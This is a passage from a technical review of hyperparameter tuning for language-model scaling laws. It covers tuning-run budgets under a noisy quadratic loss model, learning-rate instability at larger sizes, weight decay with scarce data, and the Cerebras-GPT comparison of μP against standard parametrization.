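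A search of 128 configurations is too small to distinguish these laws. At 4M, about ten of the 128 would fall within 0.1 bits of the minimum, and the best would typically be about 0.01 bits above it. That gap is three times the largest difference between the two laws in the fitted range, and it varies from sample to sample. A longer search would reduce the gap, but the random seed would still affect the loss. Kaplan's figure for this effect, 0.02 nats, is about 0.006 bits per character, which is also more than the difference between the laws. The team used the same seeds throughout, so the spread among their estimates of E doesn't include seed variation.

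Porian and colleagues' estimate of E was unstable too, even after tuning. Unstable estimates of E also affect comparisons between methods. When Lourie and colleagues compared two placements of a transformer's normalization layers, the placement predicted to perform better at very large sizes depended on whether they required both laws to share one value of E.

They conclude that estimates of E, the irreducible loss, are unreliable until the loss begins to level off. Hoffmann's formula predicts a reducible loss of about 2.3 nats for a 34M-parameter model trained on 32 tokens per parameter, compared with an irreducible loss of 1.69 nats, so the loss of the largest models in the fit was far from leveling off.

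## How many tuning runs each model size needs

The best loss found by a random search falls more and more slowly as the search continues. Knowing this rate at each model size, a researcher could estimate what a longer search would gain and put extra runs where they help most. Lourie, He and Cho (2025), in *Hyperparameter Loss Surfaces Are Simple Near their Optima*, derived the rate from the shape of the loss near the best settings.

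### The loss near its best settings

At the lowest point of a smooth curve the slope is zero, so close to that point the curve looks like a parabola. The same holds when several hyperparameters vary at once. Let L₀ be the lowest expected loss at one model size and amount of data, and let x₁, x₂ and so on be distances from the best settings along suitable directions. Then

loss ≈ L₀ + c₁x₁² + … + c_γx_γ² + seed noise.

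The effective number of hyperparameters, γ, is the number of independent directions in the search space that noticeably affect the loss. It is usually well below the number of hyperparameters being tuned, because some hardly affect the loss and others can compensate for each other. For example, if raising the batch size and the learning rate together leaves the loss unchanged, the two count as one effective hyperparameter.

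A configuration comes within a gap g of the optimum if c₁x₁² + … + c_γx_γ² ≤ g. With two directions this describes an ellipse, and with three an ellipsoid. Each half-axis has length √(g/c_i), so the volume is proportional to g^(γ/2). If the search draws its configurations evenly, the share that lands within g of the optimum is

share(g) = (g/W)^(γ/2),

where the constant W is smaller when good configurations are more common. Making g four times smaller halves the share if γ is 1, but cuts it to an eighth if γ is 3.

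Lourie, He and Cho add normally distributed seed noise and call the result the noisy quadratic distribution. They compared it with 1,024 random runs in each of three settings. It matched the best 44 percent of runs for a language model with 33 million parameters, the best 57 percent for a fine-tuned BERT-like model and the best 34 percent for an image classifier. To check the noise, they retrained eight of the classifier's configurations, from very good to very bad, 128 times each. Only the worst configuration's results were clearly not normally distributed, and the amount of noise was nearly constant among the better ones.

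### How fast the best of M runs improves

The chance that M random runs all miss the region within g of the optimum is (1 − share(g))^M. The best run typically lands near the gap at which the search can expect one success, where M·share(g) = 1. Solving for g gives W·M^(−2/γ). Lourie and colleagues worked out the average for a search without seed noise:

expected gap ≈ W·Γ(1 + 2/γ)·M^(−2/γ).

Γ is the gamma function, which contributes a factor of 2 when γ is 1, 1 when γ is 2 and about 0.90 when γ is 3. Doubling the number of runs cuts the gap to 25 percent of its previous size when γ is 1, 50 percent when γ is 2 and 63 percent when γ is 3.

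At a size where γ is 2, 100 runs leave a gap of about W/100. If γ is 1, the same gap takes about 14 runs, because 2W/M² = W/100 gives M = √200. If γ is 3, it takes about 858 runs, from 0.903·W/M^(2/3) = W/100. One more effective hyperparameter can thus multiply the number of runs needed by about 7 (from γ = 1 to 2) or 8.6 (from 2 to 3), if W stays the same.

The share of configurations within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss is 7.9 percent at 4M and 28.1 percent at 134M, which allows a rough check on W. If γ is 2 at 4M, W is 0.1/0.079, or 1.27 bits. If γ is 1 at 134M, W is 0.1/0.281², which is also 1.27 bits. Because W is the same at both sizes, a drop in γ from 2 to 1 could explain the whole rise in the share. But losses also generally shrink with scale, which could explain much of the rise too, and two shares aren't enough to separate the explanations.

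With W at 1.27 bits, the expected gaps in bits per character are:

| Random runs | 4M model, γ = 2 | 134M model, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.074 | 0.008 |
| 64 | 0.019 | 0.0006 |
| 256 | 0.005 | 0.00004 |

When γ is 2, the tuning gap varies between searches by about as much as its average, so 64 runs per size still leave errors of roughly 0.02 bits that vary among the smaller models. That helps explain why the team needed 256 for an accurate forecast. Tuning could reasonably stop once the expected gap is smaller than the effect of changing the seed, which is about 0.006 bits if Kaplan's estimate carries over. According to the table, that takes about 210 runs at 4M but only 19 at 134M.

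A grid search follows a similar rule with a worse exponent. In a grid of M points over h settings, the spacing between points shrinks as M^(−1/h). The loss gap grows with the square of the distance from the optimum, so it shrinks as M^(−2/h). *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (Ghosh, Wu and Bietti, 2025) bases its analysis of grid search on this relationship. Because h counts every setting in the grid, even settings that barely matter slow the improvement. Trying two values for each of seven settings takes 128 runs, whereas a random search tries a new value of every setting in each run.

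### Measured values of γ

Lourie, He and Cho searched the same seven settings for three image classifiers of very different design and estimated γ at 2 for each. For two versions of the BERT-like model, they searched five settings and estimated γ at 1. In these cases γ seemed to depend on which settings they searched, not on the architecture.

γ seems to depend on model size. In their search across seven sizes, Lourie and colleagues found that γ fell towards 1 as models grew, with or without learning-rate decay. Training on more data had much less effect on γ. For planning experiments, they assume a γ of 2 for small models and 1 for larger ones.

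The trend is less certain than it looks from those round numbers. The fitting procedure did not allow γ to go below 1, so an estimate of 1 may only mean that the fit reached its limit. The team also fitted a different share of runs at each size. For fully trained models, they used the best 8 percent at 4M and the best 50 percent at 268M, where half the search is only 32 runs. Because γ describes the area immediately around the optimum, estimates from such different shares are hard to compare. The team also notes that the trend might change under maximal update parametrization (μP), a set of rules for scaling initialization and learning rates with width so that the best settings stay about the same.

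### Checking whether a search has finished

A researcher can use the same distribution to test whether a search has come close to the optimum. They plot the share of runs below each loss and fit the noisy quadratic to the low-loss end of the plot, starting with a loose cutoff and tightening it until the curve fits. The fitted value of L₀ then shows how much further the best loss could fall. If no cutoff gives a good fit, the search has probably missed the optimum.

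Lourie and colleagues used this test on two versions of the transformer with normalization layers in different places. At 134M parameters, they fitted the curve to the best half of the runs for one version, but only to the best tenth for the other. They judged that both searches had found the optimum but that the second version was harder to tune.

The test can work with far fewer runs than a full search. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) introduced confidence bands for the tuning curve, which plots the best score so far against search effort. Those bands assume no shape for the distribution of scores, and with 48 runs they become uninformative after the eighth run. When Lourie, He and Cho assumed the noisy quadratic distribution instead, the bands from the same 48 runs stayed useful past the end of the search.

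A good fit does not guarantee good settings, though. If the best value of a setting lies outside the range searched, the losses inside the range can still follow a smooth curve of this kind, and the search will look finished. For example, even the smallest batch size in the seven-size search may have been too large for the 4M model, and the noisy quadratic could still fit the 4M results perfectly.

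### Splitting a budget across sizes

To forecast the loss of a larger model, a researcher has to divide the tuning budget among several small sizes. Extra runs help most where the gap is still shrinking fast, where runs are cheap and where an error has high leverage on the forecast. Lourie and colleagues combine these considerations by minimizing

|h₁|·w₁·M₁^(−2/γ₁) + |h₂|·w₂·M₂^(−2/γ₂) + …

Here h_j is the leverage of the j-th size, M_j is the number of runs there, and w_j stands for W·Γ(1 + 2/γ_j). If one run costs c_j, the costs M_j·c_j must add up to the total budget. At the best split, one more unit of compute reduces the sum by the same amount, λ, at every size. This gives

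M_j = (2·|h_j|·w_j/(γ_j·λ·c_j))^(γ_j/(γ_j + 2)).

The researcher then adjusts λ until the total cost matches the budget.

The team's example has four sizes, each using four times as much of the budget per run as the one before, and a forecast one step beyond the largest. Suppose the budget is 1,000 units, one run at the smallest size uses one unit, and W is the same everywhere. Then λ is about 0.0000515·W. For the largest size, the formula gives (2·1·2/(1·0.0000515·64))^(1/3), or about 11 runs.

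| Size | Cost per run | Leverage | γ | Runs | Share of budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 1 | −0.5 | 2 | 98 | 10% |
| Second | 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | under 1% |
| Third | 16 | 0.5 | 1 | 13 | 21% |
| Largest | 64 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 68% |

The smallest models get most of the runs, although most of the compute still goes to the largest. The second size has no leverage on this forecast, so the formula assigns it no runs, but the team keeps one there to constrain the fit. Giving every size the same number of runs, about 12, would more than double the error that the formula minimizes.

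The best split also depends on the budget. With 10,000 units, the smallest size gets about 2,400 runs, and its share of the compute rises from 10 to 24 percent. Tuning gaps shrink more slowly where γ is 2, so the small models need a larger share of the compute as the budget grows.

### How far to trust the formula

Lourie and colleagues have not yet run an experiment planned this way, and several of the formula's assumptions are doubtful.

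The plan requires a value for γ before the search begins, although estimating γ can take dozens or hundreds of runs. The team suggests assuming values and checking them afterward. A wrong guess can cause a large error at the largest model sizes, where the plan relies on very few runs. If γ were actually 2 at all four sizes in the example, the error would be about five times larger than planned.

The derivation also leaves out seed noise, so it assumes the best loss can only approach L₀ from above. In practice, the best of several nearly equal runs probably had a lucky seed, and its loss may fall below L₀. On the earlier estimate of W, about nine of 128 runs at 134M would have expected losses within 0.006 bits of the optimum, so luck would affect the best loss more than the remaining tuning gap would. Retraining the best few configurations with new seeds would fix this, but trying more configurations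 would not.

Another assumption is that the compute for a run grows in proportion to the number of parameters. This holds only if every model trains on the same number of tokens. When tokens grow with parameters, compute grows with the square of model size, as the team says elsewhere in the paper. The table still holds if each model is twice the size of the one before, because each run then takes four times the compute. But if each model has four times as many parameters as the one before, the runs take 1, 16, 256 and 4,096 units of compute, and the plan in the table would take 48 times its intended budget. For that much compute, the formula gives about 750 runs at the smallest size, 21 at the third and 10 at the largest. The team's practical instructions avoid this mistake by calculating compute as 6ND.

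The sum of the absolute errors overstates the expected net error, because a tuning gap at the smallest size lowers the forecast and gaps at the two largest raise it, so they partly cancel. In the example, the expected net error is only about 60 percent of the sum. Minimizing the net error instead would be unwise, because the formula would then leave the small models badly tuned to offset errors in the large ones. A safer correction is to fit the scaling law to the estimates of L₀ rather than to the best losses, which removes the average gap if the noisy quadratic fits well.

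The single run at the second size may be the most serious problem. That size has zero leverage only if the irreducible loss E is known. When E has to be fitted, the middle sizes help determine how the curve bends, and one random configuration has an expected gap of around half of W, which is enough to ruin the fit.

### Choosing runs as results come in

A researcher can choose each run based on the results of earlier ones instead of planning every run in advance. In *Spend Less, Fit Better*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) score each possible run by how much it should reduce uncertainty about the large models of interest, relative to the compute it needs. Their method allows for noise and for several different curves fitting the data so far. They tested it on 65 scaling laws by revealing the results of existing experiments to it one at a time. It often predicted nearly as well as a fit to all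 the data while using about 10 percent of the compute.

Chen, Ament and colleagues (2026), in *Efficiently Estimating Optimal Hyperparameter Scaling Laws through Power-Law Entropy Search*, used real training runs to test an adaptive method for predicting a larger model's best learning rate, not its loss. The method uses runs at each size to narrow the search at the others, and it can stop when the prediction for the target size is certain enough. It predicted the best learning rate accurately with less than a tenth of the compute that grid search needed.

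These runs varied only the learning rate and kept the batch at about 4.2 million tokens. At that batch size, the smallest model, with 9.4 million parameters, got only about 48 updates, so it was probably far from its tuned frontier. Chen and colleagues also found that a grid search worked better when they spread runs evenly over the sizes than when they concentrated them on small models. This result doesn't contradict the allocation formula, which gives small models most of the runs but little of the compute.

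Stopping poor runs early can also save compute. *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) uses successive halving, which repeatedly drops the worst runs and continues the rest. A statistical model then extrapolates the unfinished learning curves. In a test on simulated curves, this extrapolation brought the fitted law much closer to the true one.

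If the best settings hardly change with size, a researcher can tune a small model and train the large one just once. Ghosh and colleagues worked out when this beats tuning the large model directly. Suppose that, as a network's width n grows, its best loss converges at the rate n^(−p) and its best settings converge at the rate n^(−q). Because the loss is quadratic near the optimum, reusing settings from width n raises a very wide model's loss by about n^(−2q). Reusing settings is more efficient in the long run if 2q is greater than p, meaning that the loss added by slightly wrong settings shrinks faster than the benefit of extra width.

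Even under μP this doesn't always happen. In one of their artificial learning problems, the best learning rate for networks up to a width of 8,192 was clearly wrong for wider ones. More runs on the narrower networks would have given a more precise estimate of their best learning rate, but it would still have been wrong for the wider networks.

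## When larger models suffer more from poor tuning

The plan for splitting a tuning budget gives small models most of the runs, on the assumption that larger models are easier to tune. Some experiments suggest the opposite, with larger models failing at learning rates that work for smaller ones, or losing more performance when all sizes use the same setting.

### Divergence at high learning rates

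Teams training large transformers have reported runs that broke down with settings that had worked at smaller sizes. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, reproduced such failures in small models by raising the learning rate. To compare sizes, they defined learning-rate sensitivity as

sensitivity = average over η of [min(ℓ(η), ℓ₀) − ℓ*].

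Here η is the learning rate, ℓ(η) the final loss at that rate, ℓ* the best loss at any rate tried, and ℓ₀ the loss before training. The average covers seven rates from 0.0003 to 0.3, each about three times the last. Capping the loss at ℓ₀ limits how much a diverged run can add to the average.

Even with the cap, diverged runs dominate the average. An untrained model spreads its probability roughly evenly over the 32,101 tokens in the vocabulary, so ℓ₀ is about ln 32,101, or 10.4 nats. If the best loss is 3 nats, one run that ends at the cap adds 7.4/7, or about 1.06 nats, to the average. Six runs that each end 0.1 nats above the best loss together add only 0.09. The measure therefore mostly reflects how many of the seven learning rates make training diverge. Two of those rates, 0.1 and 0.3, are far above what most scaling-law studies use.

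Wortsman and colleagues studied two ways training becomes unstable. One begins in the attention layers, where the model compares a "query" vector for each token with "key" vectors for other tokens. The results, called attention logits, determine how much weight each token gets. At high learning rates, the queries and keys grow, which makes the logits grow until nearly all the weight goes to a single token. A step called qk-layernorm prevents this by rescaling the queries and keys before the comparison.

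The other failure affects the output logits, the scores from which the model calculates the probability of each possible next token:

p_i = e^(y_i)/Z, where Z is the sum of e^(y_j) over the vocabulary.

Adding the same number to every output score (logit) leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the ordinary loss doesn't stop the logits from drifting up or down together. Late in training they can become very negative, and the loss rises. This failure appeared at every size in models trained without weight decay. The remedy, z-loss, adds a small penalty, 0.0001·(log Z)², to the training loss, where Z is the sum of the exponentials of the logits. In the larger models, weight decay also helped prevent the failure.

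Without qk-layernorm, larger models diverged at lower learning rates. With it, models were much less sensitive to the learning rate, and one with 1.2 billion parameters trained successfully even at a rate of 0.3. But sensitivity rose with model size in both cases, and adding layers raised it faster than widening them. A longer warmup reduced sensitivity, most clearly in the larger models.

In the team's experiments, every run whose largest attention logit exceeded about 10,000 had diverged. Extrapolating from smaller models, the team predicted that a 4.8-billion-parameter model without qk-layernorm would cross that threshold at a learning rate of 0.01, and the model did diverge when they trained it.

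Training length helps reconcile these results with the difficulty of tuning small models. In their 2023 experiments, Wortsman and colleagues trained every model for 100,000 updates on 13.1 billion tokens. In Lourie and colleagues' search, a 4M model got a few thousand updates at most. Having too few updates is one of the main reasons small models do badly in other studies, but the small models in the 2023 experiments had enough.

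A newer experiment also found that larger models fail at lower learning rates. *LayerRoPE* (Srivastava and Kanan, 2026) proposes a change to a transformer's normalization layers and tests it with Wortsman's measure. The table gives its results for the usual design, Pre-Norm, without the change.

| Model size | Best learning rate | Largest stable rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58M | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.46 |
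| 368M | 0.004 | 0.008 | 1.07 |
| 1.3B | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 1.16 |

At 58M and 1.3B parameters, the best learning rate was also the highest that worked, and doubling it made the run fail. A learning rate tuned on the smallest model would be far too high for the largest.

The size of the trend is uncertain because the training recipe also changed with model size. Warmup took up 10 percent of the run at the two smaller sizes but only 1 percent at 1.3B. In another experiment with a 10 percent warmup, Srivastava and Kanan trained a 1.3B Pre-Norm model at a learning rate of 0.002, four times the largest stable rate in the table. The range of learning rates tested also differed between sizes. For a second design, Peri-Norm, sensitivity rose from 0.44 to 1.31 and then fell to 0.51 across the three sizes, but the 1.3B sweep stopped at a rate of 0.008, while the 368M sweep went up to 0.1.

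The proposed change to the normalization layers cut Pre-Norm's sensitivity to 0.12, 0.36 and 0.11 at the three sizes. The architecture therefore affected sensitivity at least as much as size did. The optimizer may also matter. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports that optimizers using only the signs of their update values became more sensitive to the learning rate as models grew from 124 to 210 million parameters, while AdamW's best settings stayed the same. That range is too narrow to establish a trend.

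### Loss close to the best learning rate

A model that fails at extreme learning rates can still train well when the rate is only slightly off. In *Time Transfer*, Filatov, Ebert and colleagues (2024) studied these smaller errors, defining sensitivity as the loss above the minimum when the learning rate is a given multiple of its best value. They varied model width under μP, which is meant to keep the best learning rate the same as width changes.

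After 34 billion tokens of training, the loss curves had nearly the same shape for models of 32 million to 5 billion parameters, so width had little effect on sensitivity. Longer training cut the sensitivity by up to half with each fourfold increase in tokens, from 2.1 to 8.6 to 34 billion, for a total reduction of up to fourfold.

In most model ladders, the larger models also train on more tokens, so they may be less sensitive mostly because of longer training rather than size. The drop in sensitivity could also affect the loss exponent. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, quadrupling both parameters and tokens cuts the reducible loss by 32 to 38 percent. If sensitivity falls by 50 percent over the same step, a given mistake adds a larger percentage to the reducible loss of small models, and the fitted exponent comes out too high. But 50 percent is the upper end of what Filatov and colleagues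 found. With their smallest batch in this comparison, 262,144 tokens, the reduction was weaker or uneven.

Their result for width seems to conflict with that of Lourie and colleagues, who found that enlarging a model greatly reduced its sensitivity if it also trained for long enough. Differences between the experiments could explain this. Lourie and colleagues didn't use μP, they started at 4 million parameters instead of 32 million, and their search ranges may have suited the larger models better.

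Wortsman and colleagues saw no meaningful change in sensitivity when they halved or doubled the length of training. Their sensitivity measure is an average that depends mostly on learning rates far from the best one, where longer training may not help. They also lowered the learning rate over each run, while Filatov and colleagues kept it constant after warmup. *Straight to Zero* (2025) found that a poor choice of peak rate raised the loss less when the learning rate fell linearly to zero. With that schedule, the best peak rate also hardly changed as training got longer, whereas the best constant rate fell substantially.

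Batch size also complicates the comparison. *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025) tested batch sizes from 1 to 4,096 and found that small batches were much more tolerant of poor learning rates and poor values of β1 and β2 in Adam, the optimizer that AdamW modifies. With a batch size of one, the loss was nearly optimal across the whole range of values tested. Filatov and colleagues estimated that the critical batch size grows roughly in proportion to the number of training tokens and doesn't change with width under μP. A batch size that suits a large model's long run may therefore be well above the critical size for a small model's short one. If every model in a ladder uses that batch size, the small models can look inherently sensitive to tuning even though the batch size is the cause.

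Very small errors in the learning rate hardly matter at any model size, because the loss curve is flat at its minimum. *Rethinking Language Model Scaling under Transferable Hypersphere Optimization* (2026) tested how well a few runs could locate that minimum. With five learning rates per sweep, the estimated best rate was off by at most 4.1 percent on average, and the estimated best loss by only about 0.001 nats. The estimates are this precise only when the curve is close to a parabola, which it isn't when the sweep includes diverged runs.

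The best rate is harder to determine than the best loss. Filatov and colleagues found that changing only the random seed could shift the best rate by a factor of two, so a twofold difference between two models is weak evidence that the larger one needs a different rate.

### Weight decay when data is scarce

Larger models can also do worse because a standard setting suits models less as they grow. Kim, Kotha and colleagues found a clear case of this when they trained models repeatedly on a small dataset in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), a study of how to train when computing power is plentiful but text is scarce.

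They trained models of 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, they tuned the learning rate and the number of passes through the data at each size. The 1.4B model still ended with a higher loss than the 600M one, and a nearly tenfold increase in size lowered the loss by less than 0.1 nats. The larger models were probably overfitting, learning details of the training text that don't help with new text. When the team limited every model to four passes, training loss kept falling with size while the loss on new text eventually rose.

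Then they tuned weight decay as well:

| Model size | Best weight decay | Best learning rate | Best number of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150M | 0.8 | 0.003 | 16 |
| 300M | 1.6 | 0.003 | 16 |
| 600M | 3.2 | 0.001 | 8 |
| 1.4B | 3.2 | 0.001 | 8 |

With these settings, loss fell steadily with size and followed

L = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02,

with N in billions of parameters. This gives roughly 3.8 nats at 150M and 3.47 at 1.4B. The best loss at any size with the standard weight decay was 3.75. These figures imply that the standard value raised the 1.4B model's loss by about 0.3 nats, but the 150M model's by no more than about 0.1. A gap that grows with size makes scaling look less useful than it is, and here it was large enough to reverse the trend between the two largest models.

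Tuning only the smallest model didn't solve the problem. When Kim and colleagues used its weight decay of 0.8 at every size and retuned the other two settings, the loss no longer fell steadily. When they instead fixed the number of passes at the smallest model's best value of 16, loss leveled off much sooner than with full tuning.

However, the best weight decay rose with the number of parameters and fell with the amount of data, and it stayed around 0.8 when the team increased both in proportion. A fixed weight decay might therefore do much less harm in an ordinary ladder, where data grows with the model. The 1.4B model in this experiment, by contrast, had seven parameters for every distinct token, 140 times the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues' law recommends.

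The fitted curve also warrants some caution because it has three adjustable constants and only four points, which makes a close fit easy to get. The 1.4B model had 16 layers while the 600M one had 24, which may have contributed to the larger model's poor result under the standard settings. Even so, changing the weight decay was enough to make it the best of the four.

Batch size can have a similar effect. In *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining*, Min (2026) trained models repeatedly on the same one billion tokens and tuned the learning rate, weight decay and number of passes for each batch size. The losses below are for batches of 64 and 512 sequences, each 4,096 tokens long.

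| Model size | Loss, batch of 64 | Loss, batch of 512 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 153M | 3.332 | 3.416 | 0.084 |
| 474M | 3.093 | 3.136 | 0.043 |
| 1.5B | 2.977 | 3.124 | 0.147 |

Going from the 474M model to the 1.5B model lowered the loss by 0.116 nats with the smaller batch but by only 0.012 with the larger one, so a researcher who used only the larger batch might have concluded that the bigger model was hardly worth training. The larger batch hurt the largest model the most and the middle-sized model the least, so the harm doesn't rise steadily with size.

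Min found weight decay less important than Kim and colleagues did. With a batch size of 64, the best weight decay for the first pass, 0.3, stayed best as the number of passes grew. Batch size can't explain the disagreement, because Kim and colleagues also used 64. But they had only a fifth as much data, and Min found that tuning weight decay matters more when data is scarcer. They also kept the text in the same order on every pass, whereas Min reshuffled it. In a direct comparison at 1.5B, reshuffling lowered the loss from 3.011 to 2.977.

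AdamW has a lesser-known setting that can also become unsuitable as models grow. When AdamW divides by the typical size of a parameter's gradients, it first adds a tiny constant, usually 10^−8, to avoid dividing by zero. Wortsman and colleagues found that gradients shrink as models and learning rates grow. In a 4.8B model with a learning rate of 0.3, gradients were about as small as the constant, which made the updates too small. Lowering the constant to 10^−15 improved the loss.

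### How the measures relate to errors in scaling laws

The results conflict partly because the studies measure different kinds of sensitivity, each of which causes a different error in a scaling law. The table assumes that the irreducible loss is known.

| What the experiment measures | What happens as models grow | Effect on a fitted law |
|---|---|---|
| How many high learning rates break training (Wortsman and colleagues; Srivastava and Kanan) | Usually more of them do | If all sizes share a high rate, large models do worst and the loss exponent is too low |
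| How wide the region of good settings is (Filatov and colleagues; Lourie and colleagues) | It widens, or stays the same under μP | Equally short searches leave larger gaps at small sizes, which adds scatter and can make the loss exponent too high |
| How far one fixed setting is from the best one (Kim and colleagues; Porian and colleagues) | The distance grows away from the size that the setting suits | The loss exponent is too high or too low, depending on which models the setting suits |

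A large model can be less sensitive to a hyperparameter than a small one and still lose more when both use the same setting. As before, the tuning gap is approximately s·d², where s is the model's sensitivity and d is the number of doublings between the learning rate used and the best one. For example, suppose that both s and the best learning rate halve with each fourfold increase in model size, and that s is 0.04 nats for the smallest model.

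| Model size | s | Gap if all use the 4M model's best rate | Gap if all use the 256M model's best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4M | 0.04 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 16M | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 64M | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 256M | 0.005 | 0.045 | 0 |

With the small model's learning rate, the loss gap grows with model size even though sensitivity falls. Adding these gaps to the invented ladder, whose true loss exponent is 0.10, gives a fitted exponent of 0.092. Using the large model's learning rate instead gives 0.139. In this example, the same mismatch distorts the fitted exponent far more when it affects the small models.

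The approximation leaves out divergence, which would change the first case. The 4M model's best rate is eight times the 256M model's, and Srivastava and Kanan's Pre-Norm runs failed at two to five times their best rates, so the 256M model would probably fail at the 4M model's rate. A researcher would notice the failed run and might lower the learning rate for the whole ladder until the largest model trained properly. That would move the ladder toward the last column of the table, where the small models have the largest gaps. The instability of large models can thus leave small ones poorly tuned, and the researcher would see no sign of this during training because no run diverges at the lower rate.

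## Cerebras-GPT: the same sizes with two ways of setting hyperparameters

μP tries to keep the best learning rate nearly the same at every model size, so that small and large models can safely share one. *Tensor Programs V* (2022) turned μP into a practical method of tuning a small model and copying its settings to a large one. A year later, the chip company Cerebras trained five model sizes both with and without μP, which gives a small but direct test of whether better settings make a scaling law smoother.

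### Why the best learning rate depends on width

A layer's width, n, is the number of values it receives for each token, and each of its outputs is a weighted sum of those values. At the start of training the weights are random, so many terms cancel and the sum grows only as √n. Adam and AdamW then change every weight by roughly the learning rate η in whichever direction lowers the loss. These changes tend to line up with the inputs, so their effects add together instead of canceling, and the output shifts by about nη. If the inputs are about 1 in size and η is 0.001, one update can shift the output by 0.26 at a width of 256 and by 1.02 at a width of 1,024. The wider layer needs about a quarter of the learning rate to change by the same amount.

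Under standard parametrization, every layer shares one learning rate, so a rate low enough for a wide model's hidden layers makes its embeddings learn too slowly. The model looks up each token's embedding instead of computing it as a sum, so an update changes an embedding value by about the learning rate η at any width. In *Tensor Programs V*, a transformer of width 8,192 did worse under standard parametrization than under μP, even after its learning rate was tuned.

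μP gives each kind of layer its own rule. Let m be the width of the new model divided by the width of the tuned one. The table uses the values that Cerebras found for a model of width 256 and shows what happens when the width is four times larger.

| Setting | Rule | Width 256 (m = 1) | Width 1,024 (m = 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of initial hidden weights | σ/√m | 0.08 | 0.04 |
| Learning rate of hidden layers | η/m | 0.006 | 0.0015 |
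| Multiplier on the output scores | 1/m | 1 | 0.25 |
| Learning rate of embeddings | η | 0.006 | 0.006 |

The product of width and hidden learning rate is 1.536 in both columns, so an update has about the same effect on a hidden layer in both models. The models use an output multiplier because they reuse the embedding table as their last layer, and the table's learning rate doesn't fall with width. Without the multiplier, the output scores would change four times as much in the wider model.

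The benefit can be large. For a translation model with 40 million parameters, copying settings from a version a quarter as wide made training diverge under standard parametrization. Under μP, the copied settings did slightly better than tuning the full model directly with the same compute. *Tensor Programs V* also tuned a 40-million-parameter model and used its settings for a version of GPT-3 with 6.7 billion parameters. The tuning took 7 percent as much compute as the large run. The large model reached a loss of 1.98 nats, compared with 2.03 for a rerun with GPT-3's original settings. The two models also differed in how they encoded word positions and in numerical precision, so the improvement can't be attributed to tuning alone.

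### The Cerebras-GPT comparison

In *Cerebras-GPT*, Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023) trained seven models with standard parametrization, from 111 million to 13 billion parameters, on about 20 tokens per parameter. They took the learning rates and batch sizes for these models from earlier work. For the μP series, they chose the learning rate, the spread of the initial weights and a multiplier for the embeddings with a random search of 200 configurations on a 40-million-parameter model. They then used those three values for five models of up to 2.7 billion parameters.

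They fitted a scaling law to the standard series:

L = 0.5066 + (C/5.984×10^22)^(−0.0737).

The last two columns of the table give each model's distance from this curve, calculated from the published losses and the paper's compute formula.

| Model | Learning rate, standard | Loss, standard | Loss, μP | Distance, standard | Distance, μP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111M | 0.0006 | 2.608 | 2.588 | +0.3% | −0.5% |
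| 256M | 0.0006 | 2.349 | 2.359 | −0.9% | −0.5% |
| 590M | 0.0002 | 2.181 | 2.155 | +0.6% | −0.6% |
| 1.3B | 0.0002 | 1.997 | 1.984 | +0.3% | −0.3% |
| 2.7B | 0.0002 | 1.834 | 1.846 | −0.9% | −0.2% |
| 6.7B | 0.00012 | 1.704 | – | +1.0% | – |
| 13B | 0.00012 | 1.572 | – | −0.6% | – |

Dey and colleagues report that the μP models had 0.43 percent lower loss than the curve on average. They report a standard deviation of 0.66 percent for the standard series and 0.04 percent for μP. The published losses at the five shared sizes match the 0.66 percent figure but give about 0.12 percent for μP. The standard series is therefore five or six times as scattered as μP, rather than the sixteen times implied by the reported figures.

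At each of the three learning rates in the standard series, the loss improves relative to the curve as the models get larger. This would be expected if each rate was too low for the smallest model that used it and closer to right for the largest. The learning rates for the μP models' hidden layers were between 2.4 and 5 times higher than those of the standard models of the same size. Dey and colleagues don't propose this explanation, and seven runs are too few to establish it, especially since batch size also changed along the series.

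### How much five runs can show

The difference in scatter is probably real, since a gap this large would appear less than 1 percent of the time if both series had the same underlying scatter. But chance probably also reduced the scatter in the μP series somewhat. Dey and colleagues estimate that changing the random seed moves the loss by about 0.35 percent. With that much noise, five runs would land within 0.12 percent of a smooth trend only about 3 percent of the time, and within 0.04 percent about once in 2,000 attempts. The seed estimate comes from runs of up to 590 million parameters, so it may be too high for the larger models.

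The evidence for a lower average loss is weaker. The 0.43 percent figure comes from comparing the μP models with a fitted curve. Compared with the actual standard models, the μP models had lower loss at three sizes and higher loss at two. Their loss was 0.31 percent lower on average, with a standard error of 0.36 percentage points.

Dey and colleagues believe they were "just lucky" with the settings of the standard 2.7B model, which beat its μP counterpart. Leaving it out would raise μP's average advantage to 0.55 percent. However, the standard 256M model was just as far below the curve, and they did not attribute that result to luck. Removing a standard run because it did well also favors the μP series.

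With the irreducible loss fixed at the published 0.51 nats, the loss exponent is 0.075 for the standard models and 0.073 for the μP models, a difference smaller than the standard error of the standard models' exponent. The inherited settings scattered the points around the fitted line but didn't noticeably change its slope. A law fitted to the standard models of up to 6.7 billion parameters predicted the 13B model's loss to within 0.5 percent. Dey and colleagues trained no μP model above 2.7B, so there is no matching test for μP.

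The experiment also can't separate the effect of μP from the effect of tuning, because only the μP series had a hyperparameter search, of 200 runs. A third series, with standard parametrization and a search at each size, would have shown how much of the improvement came from μP. A smaller problem is that the paper describes the μP features as the only changes, but its table of settings lists cosine learning-rate decay for the standard 1.3B and 2.7B models and linear decay for all the μP models.

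### Depth

μP's theory covers width, but developers usually make models deeper as well. The tuned Cerebras model had 32 layers, while the five models that used its settings had between 10 and 32.

In a transformer, each block adds its output to a running total that passes through the whole network. With more blocks, the total grows and each training update changes the network in more places. The obvious remedy is to multiply each block's output by L^(−α), where L is the number of layers, but researchers have disagreed about what α should be.

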